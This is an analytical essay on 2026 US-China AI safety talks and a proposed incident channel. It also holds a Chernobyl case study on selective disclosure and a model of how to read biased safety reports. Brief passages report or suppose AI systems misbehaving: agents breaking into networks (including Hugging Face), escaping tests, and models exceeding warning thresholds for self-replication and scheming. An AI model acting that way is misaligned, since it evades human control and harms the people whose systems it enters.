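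If allied testing bodies suspect that someone is intercepting their messages, they may leave out a bad result that they don't need to mention. An intelligence service that reads those messages may assume they are candid and wrongly conclude that there was no bad result.

### What Washington said in autumn 2026

The American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed. The Biden administration had held one round of such talks in Geneva two years earlier.

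Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, four days before Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House. ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026) reports that Bessent told journalists afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent also called for more transparency between the two leading AI powers.

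Two days later, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). On the morning of the 24th, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his name for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" Hours later, Xi stood next to him and said that AI development must always be under human control.

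On the 25th, the White House announced that the two countries had set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to establish a channel for incidents.

Roytburg saw this as an early sign that the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy didn't fully match. The two differ less than they appear to, because a line for reporting accidents doesn't limit what any company can build. A president can consistently oppose global controls and still want a call if a Chinese AI agent escapes human control.

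The proposal wasn't secret either, since Bessent had announced it to reporters before the UN speech. Washington used different speakers for the two messages. Trump mostly addressed people who dislike regulation, while Bessent addressed Beijing and anyone worried about accidents. Anyone could read both messages, but each group could pay more attention to the one it preferred.

This makes the American position hard for Beijing to interpret. Trump's words might be a better guide than his Treasury secretary's, because a president can overrule a secretary. But Trump agreed to the channel after telling his supporters that he opposed controls, and some of them may have disliked the agreement. That makes it slightly more credible than if he had campaigned for AI safety all along, though it isn't strong evidence because it committed him to very little.

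The same division continued in November. On the 10th, Bessent told a New York audience that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He said that the planned incident channel would let either government quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). He also warned that cooperation wouldn't mean the two countries' interests always aligned. Nine days later, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

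### Two accounts of the same meetings

The Chinese government published its own accounts of the three meetings. They differ from the American accounts, and some of the differences matter more than others.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 20 September | The United States proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents | The two teams "held dialogues on AI-related issues" |
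| Washington, 24–25 September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for SI incidents | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | The leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi said that the two countries should coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control |

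China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives the Chinese version of the New York meeting, with one sentence on AI and no mention of the American proposal for an incident channel. On 24 September China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), but it still didn't mention the channel. Two days later Beijing included the channel in its list of results. It may not have wanted to discuss an American idea before its leader had approved it.

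The wording on Washington comes from the White House fact sheet, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, and from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two texts are so similar that the governments probably drafted them together and then changed a few words.

One of those changes was the technology's name. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "AI", according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026), but the Chinese text calls the technology AI throughout. In Xinhua's report on the Shenzhen meeting, Xi talked about AI and Trump about super intelligence, so each leader could use his preferred word at home. The difference is harmless, but it shows that when the US says "the two sides agreed", China may not be willing to put the same thing in writing.

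The difference over military AI is more serious. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions was among the main achievements of Trump's trip. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), mentions no military agreement. Xi may have spoken generally about human control and Bessent took this to include weapons, or China may have agreed privately but preferred not to commit its armed forces in public.

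In November 2024, the US and Chinese governments both published their leaders' agreement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Since Beijing published that narrower promise, a third country would be unwise to count the broader promise of 2026 as a Chinese commitment until Beijing publishes it too.

Bessent's interview also had a message for Americans. He said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. An American viewer could conclude that the administration was both careful and tough, while a Chinese official would have heard both an agreement and an accusation.

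A distrustful reader can learn something from the points on which both governments' accounts agree. The two governments write for different publics, and neither has much reason to support a false claim by the other. Both accounts mention a plan for an incident channel, for example, so the plan probably exists. But governments negotiating a joint text tend to agree most easily on the vaguest parts, so the claims found this way are likely to be true without being very informative.

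### Whether the November exchange took place

The White House said the exchange would take place "by November 2026", which would have allowed it to happen in October, while China said "in November". By early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate round of the dialogue.

They may consider the Shenzhen summit to have met the deadline. Bessent had said it would advance the new dialogue, and the two leaders did discuss AI there. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes an hour-long meeting, and the leaders also had to cover trade and Taiwan, which left little time to compare ways to test a model before its release. The Chinese account mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel.

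Officials could also have met quietly, which is one advantage of a private channel. But both governments had already announced the round, so they had little reason to hide it, and they could easily have advertised holding it on time as a success. Ng notes that China's commerce ministry did announce the first meeting of another new body, the Board of Trade, held by video on 13 November. The silence about AI is therefore mild evidence that the officials either didn't meet or achieved little.

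In a Caixin column on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Abiri (2026) was already proposing that the talks also cover what developers must do before they release a system. A picture caption in the column described the next dialogue as due in November but did not indicate that it had happened. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What an incident channel can carry

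EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the public statements also left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, had raised similar questions in early October. Its post *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* quoted someone on the Chinese side of the negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. It called for them to define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control. They would also need to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen to a government that failed to report.

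Governments are hardest to persuade to report incidents that nobody else has noticed, because they can't be punished for hiding them. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. Chinese investigators may find the traces anyway, so Washington has a good reason to explain the break-in before they mistake it for an attack. The investigators can also check the explanation against the hospital's records, which makes it hard to fake. If the same agent breaks out of a test inside an American laboratory, Beijing has no records to check, and Washington has little to gain by reporting the incident.

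The channel is therefore likely to work best for accidents that cross the border. It could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, even if each side learns little from it about how often the other loses control of its models at home.

### Talks as a source of intelligence

Some of the arguments for the dialogue may make it less candid. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (July 2026) reported that some former American officials thought even dialogue for its own sake would help US national security. One of them, Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, said that talking gave the United States "visibility" into where China was going with AI and into its successes and failures. She also asked whether Americans wanted to give up the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit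 it".

This is a sensible way to persuade Americans who see talking to China as a favour to it. But Chu said it at a public event and the *South China Morning Post* reported it, so Chinese negotiators could read it before they next met their counterparts. If they expect the other side to exploit any weakness they admit, they have a reason to admit none. Chu no longer spoke for the government, though, and officials in Beijing would already have known that diplomats gather information.

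According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators similarly argued in July that Washington had asked for the AI talks because it feared it was losing the race. People in each country could therefore hear that the talks were a sign of the other side's weakness. That may have made the talks easier to accept at home, but it also gave each government's negotiators another reason to look strong.

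Some information is safe to share even with someone looking for weaknesses. A method for testing models doesn't reveal how any model performed, and a flaw the developer has already fixed is of little use to an attacker. Both sides may also want to discuss a danger that neither can exploit without being harmed itself, such as a widely available model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods fits this pattern, because a rival would learn more about how the other state looks for failures than about which failures it has found.

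### China's institute for talking to foreigners

China has a separate network, CnAISDA, that represents it in exchanges with AI safety institutes abroad. CnAISDA made its debut around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied its origins for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*.

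"How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute" attributes the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association largely to a group of prominent experts with good government connections, rather than to a ministry that wanted a new testing agency. The paper found that the association relied on its member institutions and wasn't set up to do large-scale testing of its own, as Britain's institute does, or to regulate Chinese companies.

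A foreign government that reaches an understanding with CnAISDA can't assume that any Chinese developer will act on it. The foreign government may still learn what influential Chinese scientists think, and those scientists may be able to persuade officials who do have power over companies.

Detailed test results come through other channels. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which assessed recent models for seven kinds of severe risk. It used a yellow line as an early warning and a red line beyond which the laboratory considered a model too dangerous to keep developing or using.

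| Risk | What the laboratory found |
|---|---|
| Hacking | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research by AI | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models stayed below the yellow line, but some reasoning models crossed it |
| Deception and scheming | Most models stayed below the yellow line, but some reasoning models crossed it |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models crossed the yellow line |
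| Biological and chemical weapons | The laboratory couldn't rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line |

The seventh risk was collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line for any risk, which suits a country that wants to keep releasing models. The laboratory applied its own red lines, so a sceptical reader would want to know how it chose them. But the table contains several warnings that a purely promotional report would have left out. The hacking result became outdated a year later, when Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a whole company network.

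### An offer to developing countries

China presents AI safety differently to countries that mainly want access to the technology. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it had proposed a year earlier. Roytburg counts 29 countries in it, none of them a major Western democracy. Asia Times counted 28 partner nations, probably because it left out China. Roytburg says China pitches the organization to the developing world as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate.

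Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg took this as a criticism of American controls on chip exports. But Pakistan's foreign minister also supported safety, calling for humans to keep control over AI.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, gave the Security Council another argument that suited China. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Delangue said his team tried to use closed American models to defend itself, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model. A developing country without its own AI industry could conclude that strict safeguards protect other people but leave it less able to defend itself.

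China can, without openly contradicting itself, tell Washington that AI must stay under human control and tell poorer countries that they should have more of it. But a developer can't recall a model that anyone can download, and a promise of human control is hard to keep once thousands of strangers are running the model. To make both promises convincingly, a government would have to explain how it would test open models before release.

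### Display or domestic concern

One interpretation is that Beijing's interest in AI safety is mainly for show. CnAISDA debuted at a summit abroad, works mostly with foreigners and has no authority over Chinese companies. The new international organisation promotes Chinese technology as well as cooperation. What Xi said in Washington about human control closely resembled what speakers had told the Security Council a day earlier, and Roytburg observed that his words let Beijing present itself as the responsible party. Xi also wanted Washington to relax its chip controls that week, so he had a practical reason to sound cooperative.

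The other interpretation is that Chinese leaders and scientists are worried about AI and would act on that worry even if no foreigners were watching. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for an oversight system to ensure AI safety, in a long decision on domestic reform. In April 2025 Xi told a study session of the party leadership that China should build systems for AI risk warning and emergency response. The party publishes such texts partly to make an impression, but officials across the country are also supposed to carry them out, so the texts are poorly suited to deceiving foreigners.

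In October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. EconoTimes reports that the ministries gave the risk of AI escaping control as one reason. The controls would make some foreign business harder for Chinese companies, so they are more convincing evidence of concern about that risk than a speech would be. But they would also help China keep valuable technology from competitors, and a government that cared only about that might have given the same reason.

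The Shanghai laboratory's report supports the second interpretation a little better than the first. The laboratory had to build tests for deception and self-replication, and it published some unwelcome results. But it also wrote the report in English for an international research audience, so the report could serve both purposes.

The origins of CnAISDA suggest that the two interpretations are compatible. Scientists who worry about catastrophic risks may get official support more easily if they can argue that China needs a voice at foreign summits. Officials who mainly want that voice then end up supporting people who take the risks seriously. If this happened, the foreign audience made some safety work in China possible, even though officials were partly thinking about appearances.

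A rival could learn more about how seriously Beijing takes AI safety from what it requires at home than from an institute that only attends conferences. Running such an institute requires too little sacrifice to settle the question. But if Chinese regulators made developers pass tests for loss of control before releasing a model, and delayed a popular model that failed, they would upset domestic companies and users. It would be difficult to explain that decision as a display for foreigners.

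## A historical test: the Soviet report on Chernobyl

Some secret Soviet records from the summer of 1986 are now public, so outsiders can compare what the Soviet government knew about the Chernobyl nuclear accident that April with what it published. They can't yet make that comparison for governments and AI failures. In August 1986 Soviet scientists presented a report on the accident to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, before more than 500 experts from 62 countries. Much of what the report said about the state of the reactor proved accurate, unlike much of what it said about blame.

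### What happened in the reactor

Chernobyl's fourth reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type that used water to cool its fuel. The water also absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the nuclear reaction going. Steam absorbed fewer, so when the water boiled, the reaction could speed up and make more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, where "void" means a steam bubble. At full power other effects outweighed it, but below about 20% of full power a small rise in power could keep growing.

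Operators controlled the reaction with 211 rods that absorbed neutrons. Most of the rods had a length of graphite attached below, which absorbed far fewer neutrons than water does. When a rod was fully raised, water filled the space beneath the graphite at the bottom of the core. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out and the reaction there briefly sped up. An emergency shutdown could therefore raise the reactor's power before lowering it.

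On the night of the accident, the staff were testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps after losing its steam. They planned to run the test at 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat, but the power fell to 30 and they could raise it only to 200, about 6% of full power. To reach that level they had to pull most of the control rods out of the core, but they went ahead with the test anyway. The pumps slowed, more of the water turned to steam and the power began to rise. Someone pressed the shutdown button 36 seconds after the test began, and within seconds the reactor exploded.

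The operators chose to run the test in these conditions. The designers were responsible for a reactor that became unstable at low power, and for shutdown rods that could make a surge worse.

### What Soviet leaders knew in July

On 3 July Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, reported to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. The National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986) records that he called staff mistakes the key cause but also described both design faults, including that the control rods could speed up the reaction as they entered the core. He passed on an expert group's prediction that an international inspection would leave the reactor "ostracized".

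Valery Legasov, the scientist who would present the Soviet account in Vienna, was there. He said that the reactor did not meet Soviet or international requirements and that its weak spot had been known for 15 years.

*Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986) records some of the argument over what to tell foreigners. The energy minister, Anatoly Mayorets, said that foreign publications had obviously modelled the accident already, and asked whether the government should now "present lies to the IAEA". Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted to give the world as much information as possible, especially since the West already knew the facts.

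But the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *List of Information Subject to Classification concerning Questions Associated with the Accident* (1986), stamped 28 July, classified as secret anything that revealed the "true reasons for the accident". The delegation evidently had permission to discuss some of those reasons, because its report described the positive void coefficient. It isn't clear who decided to leave out the fault in the control rods.

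### Who needed to hear what

Foreign regulators wanted to know whether a similar accident could happen at their own plants. They had experts who could check calculations, so a vague or careless technical account would have embarrassed the Soviet Union. But the foreign nuclear industry also had an anxious public at home. Nuclear Engineering International recalls that Western spokesmen stressed how different the RBMK was from their own reactors and endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error. They had little reason to dispute an account that blamed the crew of one Soviet plant.

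Soviet citizens needed to believe that the country's other reactors were safe. NZPA-Reuter's *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident* relays the Politburo's public statement, which blamed "gross breaches" of the rules by workers at the plant. This suggested that better discipline would be enough to prevent another accident. According to *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020), the physicist Andrei Sakharov was still complaining to Gorbachev two years later that foreigners knew more about events in the Soviet Union than its own people did.

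The Soviet Union's socialist allies had Soviet-supplied reactors. The European Nuclear Society notes that nobody built an RBMK, the type used at Chernobyl, outside the former Soviet Union, so Moscow could have reassured its allies by blaming a design they didn't use. However, they might then have asked what else Soviet designers had overlooked. The Soviet leadership itself may not have been clear that its allies had no RBMKs, because in Chernyaev's notes the party official Vladimir Dolgikh says that allied countries had ten reactors like Chernobyl's.

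The Soviet nuclear industry had the most to lose from a frank account of the design. An official from the nuclear oversight agency told the Politburo that 40% of the country's nuclear plants used this type of reactor. Alexander Meshkov, first deputy head of the ministry responsible for the design, kept insisting that the reactor was safe if staff followed the rules. The Vienna report defended nuclear power more broadly, saying that the future of the world economy was unimaginable without it.

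The Soviet government had little to fear, at least in the short run, from misleading any of these audiences about blame, so none of them kept it honest in the way Farrell and Gibbons describe. Operators of other RBMK reactors needed the truth about the control rods, but the government could send them instructions without telling anyone else.

### What foreign experts accepted and corrected

Abagyan, Asmolov and colleagues (1986) wrote *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences*, the report that the Soviet delegation took to Vienna. They gave the "prime cause" as an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff, and listed six violations. They also said that the reactor's positive void coefficient had made the surge worse. Foreign experts noticed this admission before the meeting, as the Los Angeles Times article *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made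 Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* shows.

The IAEA's safety advisory group, INSAG, then had a week to write its own account. Its *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, praised the Soviet experts' "frank and open presentation" and called errors and violations "the major factors" in the accident. The group found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not look for another, though it warned that some details would probably turn out to be wrong. It also criticised the reactor's design, and its first lesson was that a nuclear plant should withstand operator error as far as possible.

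INSAG revised this account six years later in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. Little was left of the six violations:

| Violation named by the Soviet report | INSAG's view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Leaving too few control rods in the core | A real violation, but the operators had not understood how dangerous it was |
| Letting the power fall far below the planned level | Apparently not an operator error as such |
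| Running all eight main pumps, some of them too fast | No rule forbade using eight pumps, but the excessive flow broke the rules |
| Blocking the shutdown signal from the two turbines | Normal procedures allowed this, and required it at low power |
| Blocking shutdown signals for water level and steam pressure | The rules would have allowed staff to block the water-level signal, but they hadn't done so; a Soviet commission did not blame them over the pressure signal |
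| Switching off the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer could approve this and had done so; it did not affect the accident |

INSAG's most striking reversal concerned the turbine signal, which would have shut the reactor down automatically at the start of the test. In 1986 INSAG wrote that this shutdown would have saved the reactor. By 1992 it thought the shutdown might well have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier than the actual accident did, because the control rods would have gone in from the same dangerous position.

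INSAG-1 also reported a rule against continuous operation below 700 megawatts, which Soviet experts had mentioned in conversation. INSAG-7 found that no such rule had existed. Shcherbina had told the Politburo in July that a regulation "now" required a shutdown if power fell to 700 megawatts, so the Soviet experts may have described a new rule as an old one, on purpose or by mistake.

The two accounts also differ on how many rods the rules required. The report for Vienna said the rules forbade running the reactor with the equivalent of fewer than 30 rods in the core. Shcherbina had given the Politburo a minimum of 15, with the chief engineer's permission needed below 26. The reactor had six to eight at the time of the test, so the staff had broken the rule either way, but the higher figure made them look more reckless.

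The leadership seems to have believed some of the false charges. Shcherbina told a top-secret Politburo session that switching off emergency cooling while the reactor was running was "categorically prohibited". He had no foreign audience to impress, so he probably believed what he said. Reporting bias, the gap between what a sender knows and what it reports, therefore explains the silence about the rods better than this mistake.

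INSAG still thought that the operators had made serious misjudgements, and was especially critical of their decision to change the test on the spot when they couldn't reach the planned power. Leaving almost all the rods so far out would have weakened the emergency shutdown even if the rods had had no design fault.

Even the revised account is disputed. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that INSAG was still wrong about the temperature of the cooling water. He had supervised the test and received a ten-year prison sentence, so he had an obvious interest in shifting the blame. But INSAG accepted that nobody may ever know for certain whether the rods caused the final surge.

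### How the fault in the rods came out

The Soviet report helped foreign analysts find the fault it had left out. The delegation had supplied data on the positions of the rods, the reactor's power and how that power was distributed through the core. The distribution implied that steam had a weaker effect than analysts had first assumed. With the weaker effect, some of them couldn't reproduce the surge that Soviet scientists had described, so they looked for something else that could have added power. According to INSAG-7, the first public suggestion that the rods had done so apparently came from Western analyses.

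Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at another Vienna conference in 1987. Two later Soviet investigations gave more of the history, including that engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the problem in 1983. The chief designer had told the other RBMK plants about it and promised changes, but he never made them. Armen Abagyan, who chaired one of these investigations, had been on the team that wrote the 1986 report.

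That report also contained a clue to the fault in its list of planned repairs. Abagyan and colleagues said that operators would no longer be able to pull the rods all the way out. At least 1.2 metres of each would stay in the core, to prevent the reaction from increasing in the lower part of the core as the rods moved down. A reader who asked why shutdown rods would increase the reaction could have found the fault.

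INSAG-1 mentioned the repair but left out this reason for it. The experts had a week to cover the accident, the fire, the fallout and the medical treatment, so they could easily have missed one sentence. The Soviet report may have included the reason because engineers at the other plants needed a repair that worked, however the accident was explained publicly.

INSAG later described the plant records behind the Soviet analysis as sparse and inaccurate, and revised by about 40 minutes the time at which the staff blocked the turbine signal. Even so, foreign physicists could put the technical data into their own models and see that the Soviet explanation was incomplete. The report was most misleading in its accusations against the operators, which these physicists couldn't check because they lacked the evidence to judge the plant's rules.

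Legasov gave a broader explanation in recordings translated as *Tape 5 Side A* (2020). He said that even after Chernobyl nobody in the Soviet Union understood the basic philosophy of safety, and that the chemical industry could have a disaster for the same reason. INSAG reached a similar conclusion in 1992, finding that the lack of a safety culture extended beyond the plant's staff to the country's designers and regulators.

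### An explosion and a test result

The Soviet government could not have kept the accident itself secret. Anatoly Dobrynin, the former ambassador to Washington, pointed out at a Politburo meeting on 28 April that the Americans would notice the explosion and the radioactive cloud, according to a record of the meeting reposted in RNA News' *Chernobyl Declassified Files Translated 4*. Sweden, about 900 miles away, had by then detected the fallout. This forced Moscow to say something, but no one abroad could determine from the fallout why the reactor had exploded.

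A bad AI test result is more like the discovery at Ignalina in 1983 than the Chernobyl disaster. Engineers at Ignalina found a dangerous fault before it had caused a disaster, and no radiation crossed a border to alert other countries. The Soviet Union had about three years to fix the fault or disclose it, and did neither. It had also kept quiet about an accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975. Chernobyl's director told the Politburo that he hadn't known about the Leningrad accident, so the secrecy had kept a warning from someone who could have used it.

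Some AI failures leave evidence abroad, and foreign laboratories can test an open-weight model much as Western physicists recalculated the Chernobyl surge. They cannot check a failed test of a closed model this way. The physicists could tell that the Soviet explanation was incomplete because they knew the laws that govern a reactor. Nobody has equally reliable laws for predicting how a closed AI model should behave.

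A government may also have a better reason to hide a fault in an AI model than the Soviet Union had to hide the fault in the RBMK's control rods. Knowing about the rods would have helped a foreign state criticise the Soviet Union, but been of little use for attacking it. A rival that learns how to get around an AI model's safeguards may be able to do so from its own territory, and the government that reported the fault might not find out until later.

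## What a rival can infer from a report written for several audiences

A rival can't check a report on a closed AI model against the laws of physics, as Western scientists did with the Soviet account of Chernobyl. But it often has some idea of what the reporting state wants people to believe, and it can correct for that, much as a house hunter assumes the rooms are smaller than an estate agent's description suggests.

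### Subtracting the bias

The standard model of *reporting bias*, the gap between what a sender knows and what it reports, comes from Fischer and Verrecchia (2000), and Nguyen's *Reporting Bias* (2015) sets it out in lecture slides. In the model, a company manager knows the firm's earnings and reports a figure to investors. The manager can push the figure up or down, but faces a penalty that rises faster as the distortion grows. Investors know the manager can do this and faces the penalty, but they don't know how much the manager cares about the share price, or whether the manager wants it to rise or fall.

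Suppose a state reports a safety score of 80 on a scale with no upper limit. A rival that knows the state always adds 8 points can subtract them and learn that the true score is 72. It would learn just as much if it knew the state always added 30. Heinle and Verrecchia (2016) make this point about firms in *Bias and the Commitment to Disclosure*. Investors who know what a firm wants can anticipate its bias and correct for it.

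The rival loses information only when it is unsure how big the bias is. Suppose the state adds 8 points on average, but more before an election and less when its testers get their way. The rival still subtracts 8, which leaves 72. But the state could have a true score of 72, or a lower one and an unusually strong reason to exaggerate. The rival should therefore move only part of the way from 60 to 72. In a simplified version of the model, the fraction is

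weight = variance of the truth / (variance of the truth + variance of the bias).

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The full formula also adds the sender's measurement error to the denominator. If true scores and biases both have a variance of 100, the weight is 100/200, or 0.5, and the rival's best estimate is 66. If the variance of the biases is only 25, the weight rises to 0.8 and the estimate to about 70. The weight is also the share of the rival's uncertainty that the report removes.

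Investors seem to consider managers' incentives when they interpret earnings reports. *Deceiving Two Masters* (Feller and Schäfer, 2019) cites a finding that investors' response to earnings depends on how much the public knows about managers' pay. A rival can similarly learn about a testing body's incentives from its legal mandate, its budget and the election calendar.

### What extra audiences do to the weight

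The state's bias also depends on how much readers trust the report, because the state gains little by slanting a report that nobody believes. Suppose true scores and the strength of the state's motive each have a variance of 1, and the bias equals the motive multiplied by the weight that readers give the report. If readers took the report at face value, giving it a weight of 1, the bias would have a variance of 1 and the correct weight would be only 0.5. If they gave it a weight of 0.5, the state would slant it half as much, the variance of the bias would fall to 0.25, and the correct weight would be 0.8. The weight readers give the report matches the correct weight at about 0.68.

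Feller and Schäfer add a second audience. Their manager wants a high share price and wants future employers to think well of the manager's talent. Neither audience knows exactly how strong these motives are, so each learns less from the report than it would if the other weren't reading. The result extends to any number of audiences. In the simplest case, all n audiences want to know the same thing, the state has a separate and equally uncertain motive to influence each one, and the weight w satisfies w = 1/(1 + nw²).

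| Who reads the report | Weight that each reader should give it |
|---|---|
| The rival | 0.68 |
| The rival and the public | 0.59 |
| The rival, the public and an ally | 0.54 |
| The rival, the public, an ally and a foreign buyer | 0.50 |

In this example, adding three audiences reduces what the rival learns by about a quarter, and the first of them causes most of that reduction. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, found a similar effect in a more general model, where showing someone's actions to new observers can leave existing observers worse informed.

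This is compatible with Farrell and Gibbons, who showed that a second audience can make a state honest, because their model makes different assumptions. In their model, everyone knows the state's stakes, and a second audience can change whether the state tells the truth at all. Here the state always distorts a little, and readers try to correct for it. An extra audience does no harm if the rival knows exactly how strongly that audience influences the state. It does less harm if a state that feels more pressure to boast at home tends to feel more pressure to be modest abroad, because the two uncertainties then partly cancel.

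Feller and Schäfer conclude that accounting rules can sometimes make a report more useful to investors by removing information about managers' talent, even though investors care about talent, because managers then have less reason to inflate the report. Similarly, a rival might learn more about safety from a safety report that left out the national ranking, since a trade ministry would have less reason to interfere with it.

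### When the report gives only a pass or a fail

Subtracting points from a reported score stops working when many states report the top of the scale. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, note that limiting what senders can say may keep the best ones from standing out. A report that says only "passed" is an extreme case. The rival can't subtract 8 points from it, and instead has to estimate how often each kind of state would report a pass.

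Suppose the rival thinks a state's models are equally likely to be well or poorly controlled. States with well-controlled models report "passed" 95% of the time, and states with poorly controlled models do so 30% of the time, through luck or weak tests. Out of 100 states of each kind, 125 report a pass, and 95 of those have well-controlled models. A reported pass therefore raises the rival's belief that the state's models are well controlled from 50% to 76%.

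The ratio of 95 to 30, about 3.2, is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly the report favours one explanation over the other. If industrial prestige leads poorly controlled states to report a pass 80% of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.2, and a reported pass raises the rival's belief only to 54%.

| What the rival believes about the motive | Poorly controlled states that report a pass | Belief in good control after "passed" | Belief in good control after "failed" |
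|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige played no part | 30% | 76% | 7% |
| Prestige ruled | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Either is equally likely | 55% on average | 63% | 10% |

A rival that can't tell which motive was dominant reaches 63%, slightly below 65%, the midpoint of 76% and 54%. The figure is lower because prestige-seeking states report more passes, so after seeing a pass, the rival should raise its estimate of the chance that prestige was dominant from 50% to about 58%.

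### Admissions of failure

A report of "failed" remains informative in every row of the table. A state gains no prestige by inventing a failure, so most states that admit one actually have one.

A rival learns less from an admitted failure when the reporting state cared most about prestige. Well-controlled states still fail 5% of their tests by accident, and these accidents make up a larger share of reported failures when poorly controlled states hide most of theirs. This assumes that a well-controlled state publishes its accidental failures, but one seeking prestige would probably rerun the test first. If rerunning cut its reported failures from 5% to 1% of tests, an admission would lower the rival's belief that the state is well controlled to about 5%.

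An admission of failure is weaker evidence of poor control if some audience rewards bad news. A testing body may report failures to get a bigger budget, or a government may do so to persuade its rival to slow down. Suppose well-controlled states report a failure 40% of the time for such reasons, and poorly controlled ones still do so 70% of the time. An admission then lowers the rival's belief that the state is well controlled only from 50% to 36%. So the rival needs to consider whether any audience would reward an admission before trusting it because it is embarrassing.

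A state can also stage an admission by disclosing a small fault in the hope that readers will then believe the rest of the report. The Soviet delegation in Vienna, for example, admitted the problem with steam but left the control rods out of its account of the causes. An admission is harder to stage if it names a fault that the state hasn't fixed, gives enough detail for others to find the fault, or makes the state lose something it wanted, such as a contract.

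Bertomeu and Cheynel point out that a true statement can deceive a reader who expects exaggeration, although a rational reader isn't deceived by exaggeration they can predict. If a state that usually adds 8 points to its score reports its true score of 72, a rival will subtract 8 and believe the score is 64. A state known for boasting could therefore report accurately in order to look weaker than it is.

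### A procedure for reading the report

An analyst can begin by noting which audience each passage serves, since a minister may have supplied the quotation at the top and an engineer the table at the bottom. Some reports make this easy, as when NIST's summary of its 2025 DeepSeek evaluation named application developers, consumers and US national security as facing possible risks. In the pass/fail example, a rival that identifies the motive can revise its estimate from 63% to either 76% or 54%, and it gains from knowing which applies.

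The analyst then asks whether the passage helps or hurts the sender with that audience, and gives more weight to passages that hurt. Some passages do both. For example, a published failure rate may reduce sales but also persuade a rival to slow down. The analyst then has to judge which effect matters more to the state, and should give the passage an intermediate weight if that is unclear.

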